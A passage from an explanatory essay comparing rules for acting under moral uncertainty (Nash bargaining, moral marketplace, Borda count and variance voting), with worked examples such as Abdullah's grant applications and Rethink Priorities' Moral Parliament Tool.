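Using random dictator as the disagreement point leads to the same lottery. The disagreement point is already a 70% chance of diverting, and any change would make one theory worse off, so bargaining leaves it unchanged. Greaves gives the example of someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability, whereas MEC would probably recommend abstaining.

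If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the trolley agent never diverts the trolley, because doing nothing is the best option for deontology and any chance of diverting would leave that theory below the disagreement point. Even 1% credence in deontology would stop an agent that was 99% sure it should save the five. Doing nothing is therefore not a neutral disagreement point in this case, though a designer might regard it as one.

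The worst case has a different drawback, which is that it can depend on options nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism and receives four applications:

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
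| Local eradication of a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat research, the worst case is (10, 0), and the disease programme wins with gains of 5 and 9, since the cash transfers and the leaflets each leave one theory with no gain. Adding the rat research lowers the worst case to (−50, 0). The product of the gains is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme, so the grant goes to cash transfers, even though the rat research had no real chance of winning. To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst case only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another.

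### Compromises and lotteries

The Nash solution is more attractive when a good compromise is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options that score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, with the worst case, (0, 0), as the disagreement point. They find that the compromise beats every other option and every lottery if the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The compromise has a product of 0.7 whatever the credence p in theory 1. Mixing in a small chance t of the first option raises theory 1's gain by 0.3t, a proportional increase of 3t/7, and lowers theory 2's gain by 0.7t, a proportional decrease of t. The mixture has a larger product only if 3p/7 is greater than 1 − p, so p must exceed 0.7. By symmetry, mixing in the third option helps only if p is below 0.3. At a credence of 0.8, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of the first option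 and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

These figures also depend on the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is random dictator, the agent should choose the compromise with certainty only for credences in theory 1 between about 0.44 and 0.56. At 0.6, it should give theory 1's favourite option a 12% chance. Credence counts twice here, because it sets both the exponents and the scores from which the bargaining starts.

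MEC also picks the compromise at credences between 0.3 and 0.7 if the scores are in common units. But if the compromise is worth only 0.45 to each theory, no weighted sum of the scores can select it, as with Newberry and Ord's compromise worth 45 points out of 100. The Nash solution still selects it, because its product is 0.45 and that of each extreme option, which gives one theory nothing, is zero. If the agent may use lotteries, the Nash solution no longer selects the compromise. At equal credences, tossing a coin between the extremes has a product of 0.5, and at unequal credences the best lottery has an even higher product.

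A designer who wants the compromise must therefore bar lotteries, which causes serious problems. Any option that leaves a theory at its worst score has a product of zero, however small the credence in that theory. A compromise worth 0.01 to each side would beat (1, 0) even if the agent had 99% credence in theory 1. In the trolley scene, both options would have a product of zero, so the rule would give no recommendation. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also notes that Nash's conditions pick out his solution only if the set of available scores is convex (has no gaps or dents), which allowing lotteries ensures.

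### Changing weights

When the agent may use lotteries, each Nash choice also maximises some weighted sum of the theories' scores. Hänni and Popper (2023) object, in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, that the weights change from one decision to the next. They compare two decisions, each with (0, 0) as the disagreement point and equal credence in two theories. The first offers (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Nash solution is a coin toss worth (0.5, 0.5). This maximises a weighted sum only if the two theories have equal weight. The second offers (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the solution is again a coin toss, now worth (1, 0.5). This maximises a weighted sum only if theory 2 has twice the weight of theory 1.

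Their objection rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the agent and each theory satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the agent never goes against a preference the theories share, the agent must maximise a single weighted sum of the theories' utilities across all its decisions.

Together, the two coin tosses are worth 1.5 to theory 1 and 1 to theory 2. The agent could instead take theory 2's favourite in the first decision and give theory 1's favourite an 80% chance in the second. That would raise both values, to 1.6 for theory 1 and 1.2 for theory 2.

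Nash bargaining breaks the independence axiom. If an agent finds A and B equally good, independence requires it to find a coin toss between them just as good as A. But when A and B are the two extreme options, each has a product of zero and the toss has a product of 0.5, so the rule ranks the toss higher. Hänni and Popper conclude that the rule is irrational. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less concerned, since any rule that really differs from MEC must break at least one axiom of expected utility. The two-decision example seems more troubling than the broken axiom, though an agent could avoid the loss by bargaining over both decisions together.

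### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

Many people who are torn between two causes want to give something to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is James, who is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with improving the welfare of animals. If each theory's score rises linearly with spending, then under MEC he should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. The Nash solution, with the worst case as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to his credences.

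But he satisfies the formula equally well if he draws lots for the whole budget, giving each cause a chance equal to his credence in the theory that favours it. The logarithm of the Nash product, p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) and so on, shows why. Logarithms flatten out as gains grow, so the rule penalises inequality between the theories. Each theory's score, however, is already an average over the lottery's possible outcomes, so if the score rises in a straight line with funding, a 60% chance of the whole budget and a certain 60% share give the same score.

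Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin. If they are right, the Nash solution recommends splitting for the wrong reason. Greaves adds that people are also drawn to hedging when their uncertainty is purely empirical, a case where the Nash solution does not support hedging. One possible defence is that if many donors tossed coins, their total giving would still be divided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to first work out what a single uncertain person should do.

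In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of MEC that puts theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. Their two main reasons were the coin toss and that bargaining's verdict changes when an agent treats several decisions as one. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question which approach is better.

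### Resistance to fanaticism

Bargaining has its clearest advantage over MEC when one theory implies enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that there are about 10¹⁹ of them, more than a billion for every human. MEC could still require her to spend nearly all her time and money on reducing insect suffering. The Nash solution stays the same even if the insect theory's scores are all multiplied by a billion. If the disagreement point is the worst case and her credence in that theory is 1%, she would devote about 1% of her effort to insects.

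This protection can fail if the disagreement point is badly placed. Suppose theory 1 has 99% credence and scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, while theory 2 has 1% credence and scores them at 0 and 1. Suppose also that disagreement scores below −99 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The Nash solution then picks option B with certainty, because both options are so far above theory 1's disagreement point that lowering theory 1's score from 1 to 0 hardly reduces its factor in the product.

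Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday button example shows both the strength and the weakness of the Nash solution. Only theory 3, with 0.1% credence, favours the button, and it is indifferent between the other options. If the disagreement point is the worst case, never pressing the button leaves theory 3 with no gain, which makes the Nash product zero. The Nash solution is then to press it with probability 0.1%, as random dictator would. MEC would press it only if theory 3's score for the button exceeded about 6.5 million.

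The other 99.9% of the time, the agent would choose option C, which is theory 1's favourite, even though theory 2 has 60% credence and ranks C last among the ordinary options. Theory 2 is in a weak bargaining position because it could lose 10,000 points. Restricting the worst case to the Pareto frontier would not help, because the button is theory 3's favourite and so lies on the frontier. Bargaining stops a theory from gaining influence by inflating its numbers, but a theory with a terrible favourite option can still get a small chance of it at every time step.

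Greaves raises a related problem, which arises if the agent has any credence in a theory that is indifferent between all outcomes. That theory gains nothing from any option, so every product is zero and the rule gives almost no guidance. A programmer could leave such theories out, but a theory that was very nearly indifferent would still have its full weight, because the rule ignores the size of the values a theory assigns.

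### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash solution but base the disagreement point on a market. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another, which they sign only if both sides benefit. The disagreement point is the outcome if they sign no contracts and each spends its share on its favourite cause. When several contracts would benefit both sides, the Nash solution selects one. The exponents in the Nash product are equal, so credence matters only through the size of the shares.

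In Torn Up, neither of Jane's representatives can offer the other anything, so she gives 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, matching her credences. Tossing a weighted coin for the whole fortune would benefit neither representative, so they have no reason to agree to it. This answers the coin-toss objection better than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's versions can, because the split is the default when the representatives make no deal.

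The marketplace theory is also less sensitive to attitudes towards risk than the Nash solution. Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health theory's score is the square root of the fraction of the money that goes to health, so it would accept a smaller share to avoid a gamble. The other theory's score rises linearly with its share. The Nash solution gives health about half the money with random dictator as the disagreement point, and about 43% with the worst case. The marketplace theory gives health 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get a smaller share because it is averse to risk.

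The representatives do trade in a case called Procreation. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and in anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people and favours a contraception programme. Both theories consider malaria nets worthwhile but less valuable than their own favourite. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these scores:

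- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m;
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each representative spends its half of the money on its favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both theories score 0. If both buy nets, both theories score 3. But each representative could then raise its own theory's score by switching to its favourite programme. For example, if the anti-natalist buys nets while the utilitarian funds fertility, utilitarianism scores 6.5 and anti-natalism scores −3.5. The representatives therefore need a binding contract to both buy nets.

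Since the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution maximises the product of the two scores, which simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)². This is largest when m = 1 and f = c = 0, so Jane should spend everything on nets. Doubling the anti-natalist scores doubles the product for every division of the money, so the recommendation stays the same. MEC also recommends nets with the original scores, but with the doubled scores it recommends spending everything on contraception, which scores 5 compared with 4.5 for nets.

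Plant (2022) points out in *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier and less formal account of the same idea, that a much richer side may prefer to act alone. In Procreation, the utilitarian representative would refuse to spend everything on nets once its credence passed 65%, because outspending its opponent would be worth more than 3 points. A partial deal would still benefit both sides. At 60%, the utilitarian side would accept spending everything on nets, but the Nash solution gives it something extra for its stronger position by putting about 12% of the money into fertility and the rest into nets.

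Ownership also limits how much a doubtful theory can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or donate them to save a child's life. He is confident that giving is optional but has some credence in Singer's view that it is required. MEC seems to require him to donate everything, because donating is certainly permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. In the marketplace, he is allowed to give just the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view. Giving everything is also appropriate, since the representative of the view that giving is optional doesn't mind how its share is spent.

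A fanatical theory also gets only a share of resources proportional to its credence. If a donor has 0.1% credence in the soul-saving religion, its representative can spend only 0.1% of the donation. This limit is sensible for charitable giving, where a small sum usually has a small effect. It would offer less protection if a tiny share of an agent's resources were enough to do something irreversible.

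### Choices that no one can divide

Many decisions have no budget to share out. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues first propose giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory. The winner decides what the agent does, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw.

One test case is Mining Safari, in which 10 giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B of a flooding mine. Completely blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns those in the other. The agent has equal credence in Singer's view, on which the animals have equal status, and philosopher Shelly Kagan's view, on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

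| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts in proportion to credence would kill every animal. Without a contract, the representatives face a coin toss between blocking shaft A and blocking shaft B, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives accept it, and it is the Nash solution. If the scores are in common units, blocking shaft B is narrowly better under MEC, with an average of 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither. The two rules therefore select different options here, though neither selects dividing the bricks.

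The lottery tickets are harder to accept when no contract is possible. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent can save two strangers by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, in front of the trolley. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives the agent a 10% chance of killing George. One of the paper's three authors finds randomising plausible in such a case, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

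The second proposal lets the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the agent then takes whichever option has the highest chance of winning. Under this rule, the agent spares George, still blocks neither shaft in Mining Safari, and would never press the doomsday button. The proposal adds a definite bargaining formula to Newberry and Ord's imagined lottery and has the same trouble with split votes.

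Like the parliament, the second proposal ignores the stakes when two options are opposed and there is nothing to trade. Plant suggests looking for a trade over time. In his example, a diner has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible. The representative that objects to meat could get its way at dinner and, in return, later accept more charity work than it would otherwise have supported.

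### Contracts over time

Lloyd's property rights approach starts with the same division of resources as the marketplace theory and develops these trades in more detail. Representatives own shares of the agent's working life as well as its money. Suppose one theory implies that climate research is the best use of a person's time, while another mainly favors donations to global health. The health representative can sell some of its working hours to the climate representative and donate the wages.

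In a numerical example, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. The most valuable good is available only now on the first theory, and only later on the second. If each theory's representative spends half the units on both occasions, the outcome scores 750 on each theory. If the first representative controls all the spending now and the second controls all of it later, the outcome scores 1,100 on each. An agent can thus give a theory more influence over the decisions that matter most by that theory's standards, without comparing stakes across theories.

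These contracts raise a problem for an agent whose beliefs change. Suppose the first representative gives up resources today in return for control tomorrow, and overnight the agent loses most of its credence in that representative's theory. Lloyd argues that the agent shouldn't be bound by its old beliefs. At each decision, it should work out which contracts the representatives would have made if it had always had its present credences and evidence, and follow those contracts. This prevents a discredited theory from benefiting from old contracts, but the agent must reconstruct its whole history of decisions every time it acts. Lloyd accepts that the procedure is complicated and leaves a simpler approximation to later work.

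Lloyd also discusses the main drawback of ignoring units. Suppose an agent moves its credence from one theory to a version that agrees with it about every choice but holds that everything matters a hundred times as much. This could change many decisions under MEC, but it changes none in the marketplace or in Lloyd's approach. Lloyd replies that units cannot be compared between theories, so there is no such difference to ignore. Anyone persuaded by MacAskill and colleagues' examples of meaningful comparisons will think that bargaining ignores relevant information.

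Nash bargaining also requires every theory to evaluate gambles as expected utility theory does, so it cannot include a theory that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome. Lloyd therefore replaces the Nash solution with Position Maximin, which uses only each theory's ranking of the possible deals. The rule considers the deals that leave no representative below the disagreement point and that cannot be improved for one representative without making another worse off. A representative's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of these deals that the representative ranks at or below it. The agent then picks the deal that makes the least satisfied representative as satisfied as possible.

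Suppose three representatives rank three such deals X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z. Everyone ranks Y first or second, so its lowest satisfaction is two-thirds. X and Z each come last for somebody, so their lowest satisfaction is one-third, and the agent chooses Y. The rule does not take into account how much better one deal is than another. But it measures satisfaction by counting deals, so the agent's choice can depend on how one counts them. For continuous resources such as time, Lloyd has to assume that there is a privileged way to measure them, such as in hours rather than hours squared.

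## Voting by rank and by normalised score

Some moral theories only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. MEC and the Nash solution both need the sizes of the gaps, so neither can include such a theory. For these cases, MacAskill and colleagues borrow from voting theory, treating each theory as a voter whose ballot weight equals the agent's credence in it.

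### The Borda count

They prefer the Borda count. An option's score under a theory is the number of options that rank below it minus the number that rank above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

In their example, a judge called Julia is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely.

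| Option | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Call a retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

Julia should convict under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, although she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last. The Borda count picks the retrial, which ranks first or second under every theory.

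The retrial would also win a head-to-head vote against either alternative, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Many of them favour rules that always elect such an option when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because an agent that becomes more confident in a theory can end up with a choice that is worse according to that theory. They describe a military commander with four plans and five theories:

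| Ranking of the plans | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D-A-B-C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D-A-C-B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B-C-D-A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C-D-B-A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

No plan beats all the others head to head. One popular rule for such cases, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. That is D at first, but B after the commander hears new arguments for the theory in the last row, even though that theory ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists has this flaw. The Borda count's choice moves in the right direction, from A to D.

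A second argument for the Borda count relies on a condition called cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks either is equally likely to be better. Among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count satisfies it. But if an agent has equal credence in the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, the Borda count produces a three-way tie, though a cautious person might prefer B. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent that is neutral about risk under MEC should be neutral here too. The tie, however, depends on treating each step in a ranking as equally large, and an ordinal theory gives no basis for doing so.

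### Added and duplicated options

The Borda count is sensitive to which options are on the list. MacAskill and colleagues consider a manager choosing among three job applicants, with 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A-B-C, 30% in one that ranks them B-C-A and 40% in one that ranks them C-A-B. The totals are 0 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.2 for C, so the manager should hire C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.2 to −0.2, so the manager should hire B, even though A was not going to get the job.

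Duplicating an option can have a similar effect. In a three-option version of the trolley problem, diverting the trolley scores 0.5, doing nothing scores 0.4 and pushing a man onto the track scores −0.9. Suppose the agent notices that it can divert the trolley by flicking the switch left or right, with the same result. Each way of diverting the trolley still scores 0.5, but doing nothing now scores 0.6 and wins.

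To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, with the sizes adding up to one. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those above. If diverting the trolley has a size of one-third, each direction of the switch gets one-sixth, and diverting wins again. This solves the problem of duplicates if the designer can recognise them and has a way to choose the sizes. It does not help the manager, because A is a different person from B and C.

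### Rescaling the scores

For an interval-scale theory, the Borda count throws away information. MacAskill and colleagues give this example, with equal credence in each theory:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

The Borda count produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best option under both theories. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that an agent should instead normalise by range, treating the best option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. If each theory's scores run from 0 to 1, B averages 0.9, and A and C each average 0.5.

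MacAskill and colleagues prefer to normalise by variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Variance voting subtracts the mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation and chooses the option with the highest value of

C₁(W₁(A) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂(W₂(A) − μ₂)/σ₂ + … + Cₙ(Wₙ(A) − μₙ)/σₙ

Here μᵢ is the mean of theory i's scores and σᵢ is their standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45. B gets 0.59, and A and C each get −0.30, so B wins again.

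Variance voting is MEC with a scale chosen by rule. Subtracting the mean shifts every option's total equally, so only the division by σ affects the choice. That division makes one standard deviation count the same under every theory. Doubling a theory's scores also doubles σ, so the change of units that redirected Jane's fortune under ordinary MEC would have no effect, and she would give everything to deworming whichever units were used. Like MEC, variance voting does not lead her to split the money.

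When there are only two options, the normalised scores are +1 and −1 for any theory that isn't indifferent between them. The option with more credence behind it therefore wins, however much is at stake. The same happens when scores are normalised by range, and in a parliament whose delegates have nothing to trade.

### Equal say

Lockhart defended his rule as fair to competing theories. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that it is arbitrary to equalise the theories' best and worst scores rather than, for example, their best and mean scores. He also doubted that fairness is relevant, since only people can be treated unfairly.

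MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness is no evidence of how two theories really compare. They think it matters when there is no fact about how they compare, because the agent still needs a scale that doesn't favour either. An agent that equates total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant will follow total utilitarianism on almost every question about population in a world of billions. If it instead equates them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, it will follow average utilitarianism on almost everything.

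Normalising by range can also favour one theory heavily. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts all acts into permissible and forbidden. If the agent equates the two theories' ranges over all possible choices, lying under absolutism is as bad as the worst catastrophe under utilitarianism. The agent then must not lie to a murderer to save its family, even if its credence in absolutism is only one in 100 million. Equalising variance shrinks the absolutist scale, because absolutism places so many acts at the extremes.

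There are two more general arguments for normalising by variance. In the first, a theory's influence is the distance of its scores from complete indifference. A theory that scores two options 3 and 4 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that scores them −4 and 1 has a standard deviation of 2.5. If we plot each pair of scores as a point on a graph, the second point is five times as far as the first from the line where both options score the same. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation for any number of options, so giving theories equal influence in this sense means equalising their variances.

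The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose we are completely uncertain about how the agent's credence is divided. A theory's voting power is then how much a small increase in the agent's credence in it would improve the agent's decision, according to that theory. Only normalising by variance makes this improvement the same for every theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also conclude that variance is the most plausible way to give theories equal say. These arguments are a good reason to prefer variance to range, but they depend on counting every option on the list, including options that no sensible agent would choose.

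Variance also provides a way to combine theories that rank options with theories that score them. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks three options A-B-C. It has 2/9 in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on a comparable scale. If the agent first merges the two scoring theories, the merged theory ranks the options C-B-A and has 5/9 of the weight, so C wins. If the agent then loses all its credence in the theory that scores A highest, A wins, because the ordinal theory now has 4/7 of the credence.

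To avoid this perverse result, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest merging everything in one step. The agent treats the ordinal theory's Borda scores as ordinary scores and gives them the same variance as the scores on the other theories' common scale, so A wins in both cases.

### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 that limits what any rule based on rankings can achieve. It concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single overall ranking without cycles. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

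- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

This version applies to the Borda count, which breaks the condition about pairs. Variance voting uses scores, so the relevant result is Amartya Sen's 1970 extension, which showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds for interval-scale scores if they cannot be compared between voters.

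Two scores on their own show only the order of the options. Suppose X and Y score 5 and 1 under a theory. Dividing by 4 and adding three-quarters turns these scores into 2 and 1 without changing what the theory implies. The size of the gap means something only in comparison with a third option, so a rule that considers just two options can use only their rankings, and Arrow's original theorem applies. Variance voting satisfies the theorem's conditions about unanimity and dictators, so it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how the theories score those two. MEC escapes the theorem by assuming a common unit. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* concludes more generally that no normalisation method can respect unanimous preferences, avoid dictatorship and be independent of irrelevant alternatives.

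Arrow used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the condition about pairs, which concerns changes in a theory's view of a third option while the list of options stays fixed. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, bargaining theorists use the same name for a different condition, the last of Nash's four, which social choice theorists tend to call contraction consistency. It requires that removing an unchosen option from the list should not change the choice if the theories' views stay fixed. Papers on AI also use Arrow's name for contraction consistency.

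The Borda count violates both conditions in the hiring case. When A withdrew, the choice changed from C to B, which violates contraction consistency. Now suppose A stays, but the theory with 40% credence ranks the applicants C-B-A instead of C-A-B. Every theory ranks B against C as before, yet B now leads with 0.6 to C's 0.2, which violates Arrow's condition.

A designer can secure contraction consistency by having the agent calculate each option's Borda score once, over every conceivable option. Removing one of the available options then won't change the order of the rest. But the order of two options can still change if a theory changes where it ranks a third, so this method doesn't escape Arrow's theorem.

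MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious it is to violate contraction consistency. People usually defend the condition as a guard against tactical voting or against a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Tactical voting isn't a danger when the voters are theories, and MacAskill and colleagues also doubt the argument about trades. A more practical concern for an artificial agent is that anyone who can add options to its list may be able to steer its choice.

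### The fourth grant application

The choice facing Abdullah, the grant-maker from the previous section, shows how this could happen under variance voting. He again gives the two theories equal credence. If all sentient creatures count (theory 1), cash transfers (a1) score 10, vegan leaflets (a2) 20, the disease programme (a3) 15 and the rat research (a4) −50. If only humans count (theory 2), the same applications score 10, 0, 9 and 0. The last four columns show each application's total under variance voting.

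| Applications | σ, theory 1 | σ, theory 2 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a4 | 4.08 | 4.50 | −0.20 | −0.09 | **0.30** | – |
| With a4 | 28.37 | 4.76 | **0.75** | −0.12 | 0.73 | −1.36 |

Without the rat research as an option, the disease programme wins. It scores 5 points (1.22 standard deviations) higher than cash transfers under theory 1 and 1 point (0.22 standard deviations) lower under theory 2. Adding the rat research increases the spread of theory 1's scores so much that the 5-point lead shrinks to 0.18 standard deviations, while the 1-point deficit under theory 2 barely changes, to 0.21. Cash transfers therefore win, even though Abdullah would never fund the rat research.

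Any score below about −39 for the rat research under theory 1 would have the same effect, if its score under theory 2 stayed at 0. Normalising by range also switches the grant from the disease programme to cash transfers. The problem is likely to be common, because an agent with many possible actions nearly always has some terrible ones. Its choice between two sensible actions could depend on whether the designer listed the terrible ones.

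Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only over the Pareto frontier, the same fix they suggest for the worst-case disagreement point. The rat research is not on the frontier, because the leaflets are as good under theory 2 and better under theory 1. With the research excluded from the calculation, the disease programme wins again.

This repair stops options that are bad under every theory from changing the agent's choice, but an option that is excellent under one theory and dreadful under another can still change it. Suppose the research has a good chance of curing migraines and scores 11 under theory 2 instead of 0. It is now the best option under theory 2, so it counts towards the variance. The grant goes to cash transfers again, even though the research still finishes far behind both cash transfers and the disease programme.

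The other repair is to measure the variance over all possible options instead of only those available. This sets the same exchange rate between theories for every decision, so removing an option from Abdullah's list could not change his choice among the rest. It would also allow some decisions to matter more under one theory than under another, which Sepielli thought any acceptable rule must allow. An agent facing two options would no longer have to choose the one favoured by the theories that together hold most of its credence.

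But nobody knows how to list every possible option or how much weight to give each one. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, mainly because an agent can do the calculation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the result might still depend on whether the set of all possible options includes some dominated ones. A learning agent could take a middle course by estimating the variance from the situations it meets in training, but its exchange rates would then depend on how it was trained.

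### Swapping rules in the Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, introduced in 2024, lets users change the rule while keeping their credences fixed. It includes 19 hypothetical charitable projects and a range of worldviews, each of which combines moral commitments with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has ratings from 0 to 1 for the importance of things such as animal welfare or future people. The software combines these ratings with how much each project promotes those things and the size of its effects. When the user selects MEC, the software treats these numbers as if they were on a common scale, which builds in an intertheoretic comparison.

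In one example, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, as a moral parliament. It used a 2019 survey to give about two-thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism. The parliament divided money between nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | Allocation |
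|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours preventing catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the next choice on each ballot. In the tool, it selects one project instead of dividing the budget, which partly explains why its results differ from those of the other rules. Bargaining spreads the money because each worldview starts with its own share and, according to Rethink Priorities, deals that benefit every worldview are rare.

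Factual assumptions can matter as much as the voting rule. The Cassandra Fund, a project that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When Rethink Priorities assumed its effects were ten times as large, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The Nash result can change even though the Nash solution does not depend on the units each worldview uses, because the new assumption changes one project's scores rather than rescaling all of a worldview's scores.

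The tool also offers the Borda count, but only for choosing a single project, since comparing every possible division of a budget would take too much computation. In Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, a parliament with equal representation uses the Borda count to choose between infectious disease projects and selects vaccine outreach. MEC, which can divide the money, gives a slight majority of it to vaccine projects. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as well off as possible, shifts money towards antiviral drugs. Users choose which projects to compare, so they could change the winner under the Borda count by adding a project that has no chance of winning.

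## How many decisions to settle at once

Adding an unwanted option can change the verdict of the Borda count or variance voting. The results of these rules, like those of the parliament and Nash bargaining, also depend on whether the agent settles its decisions one at a time or together. The same delegates in a parliament might reach different results depending on whether they vote on one dinner, a policy for all dinners, or everything the agent will ever do.

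### Votes that go round in a circle

Separate votes on narrow motions can go round in the same circle as My Favourite Option's pairwise choices. In Newberry and Ord's example, three theories each have one-third of the credence:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

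A full circle of swaps returns the agent to where it started, but adding a small fee can leave it worse off. Suppose the agent has A, and a fourth option, A-minus, is A with a small fee. All three theories rank A-minus just below A. The parliament votes to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A-minus, each time by a two-thirds majority. The agent ends up with an option that every theory ranks below the one it started with. If the parliament had voted once on all four options, no delegate would have had a reason to choose A-minus.

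### Jenny's two choices

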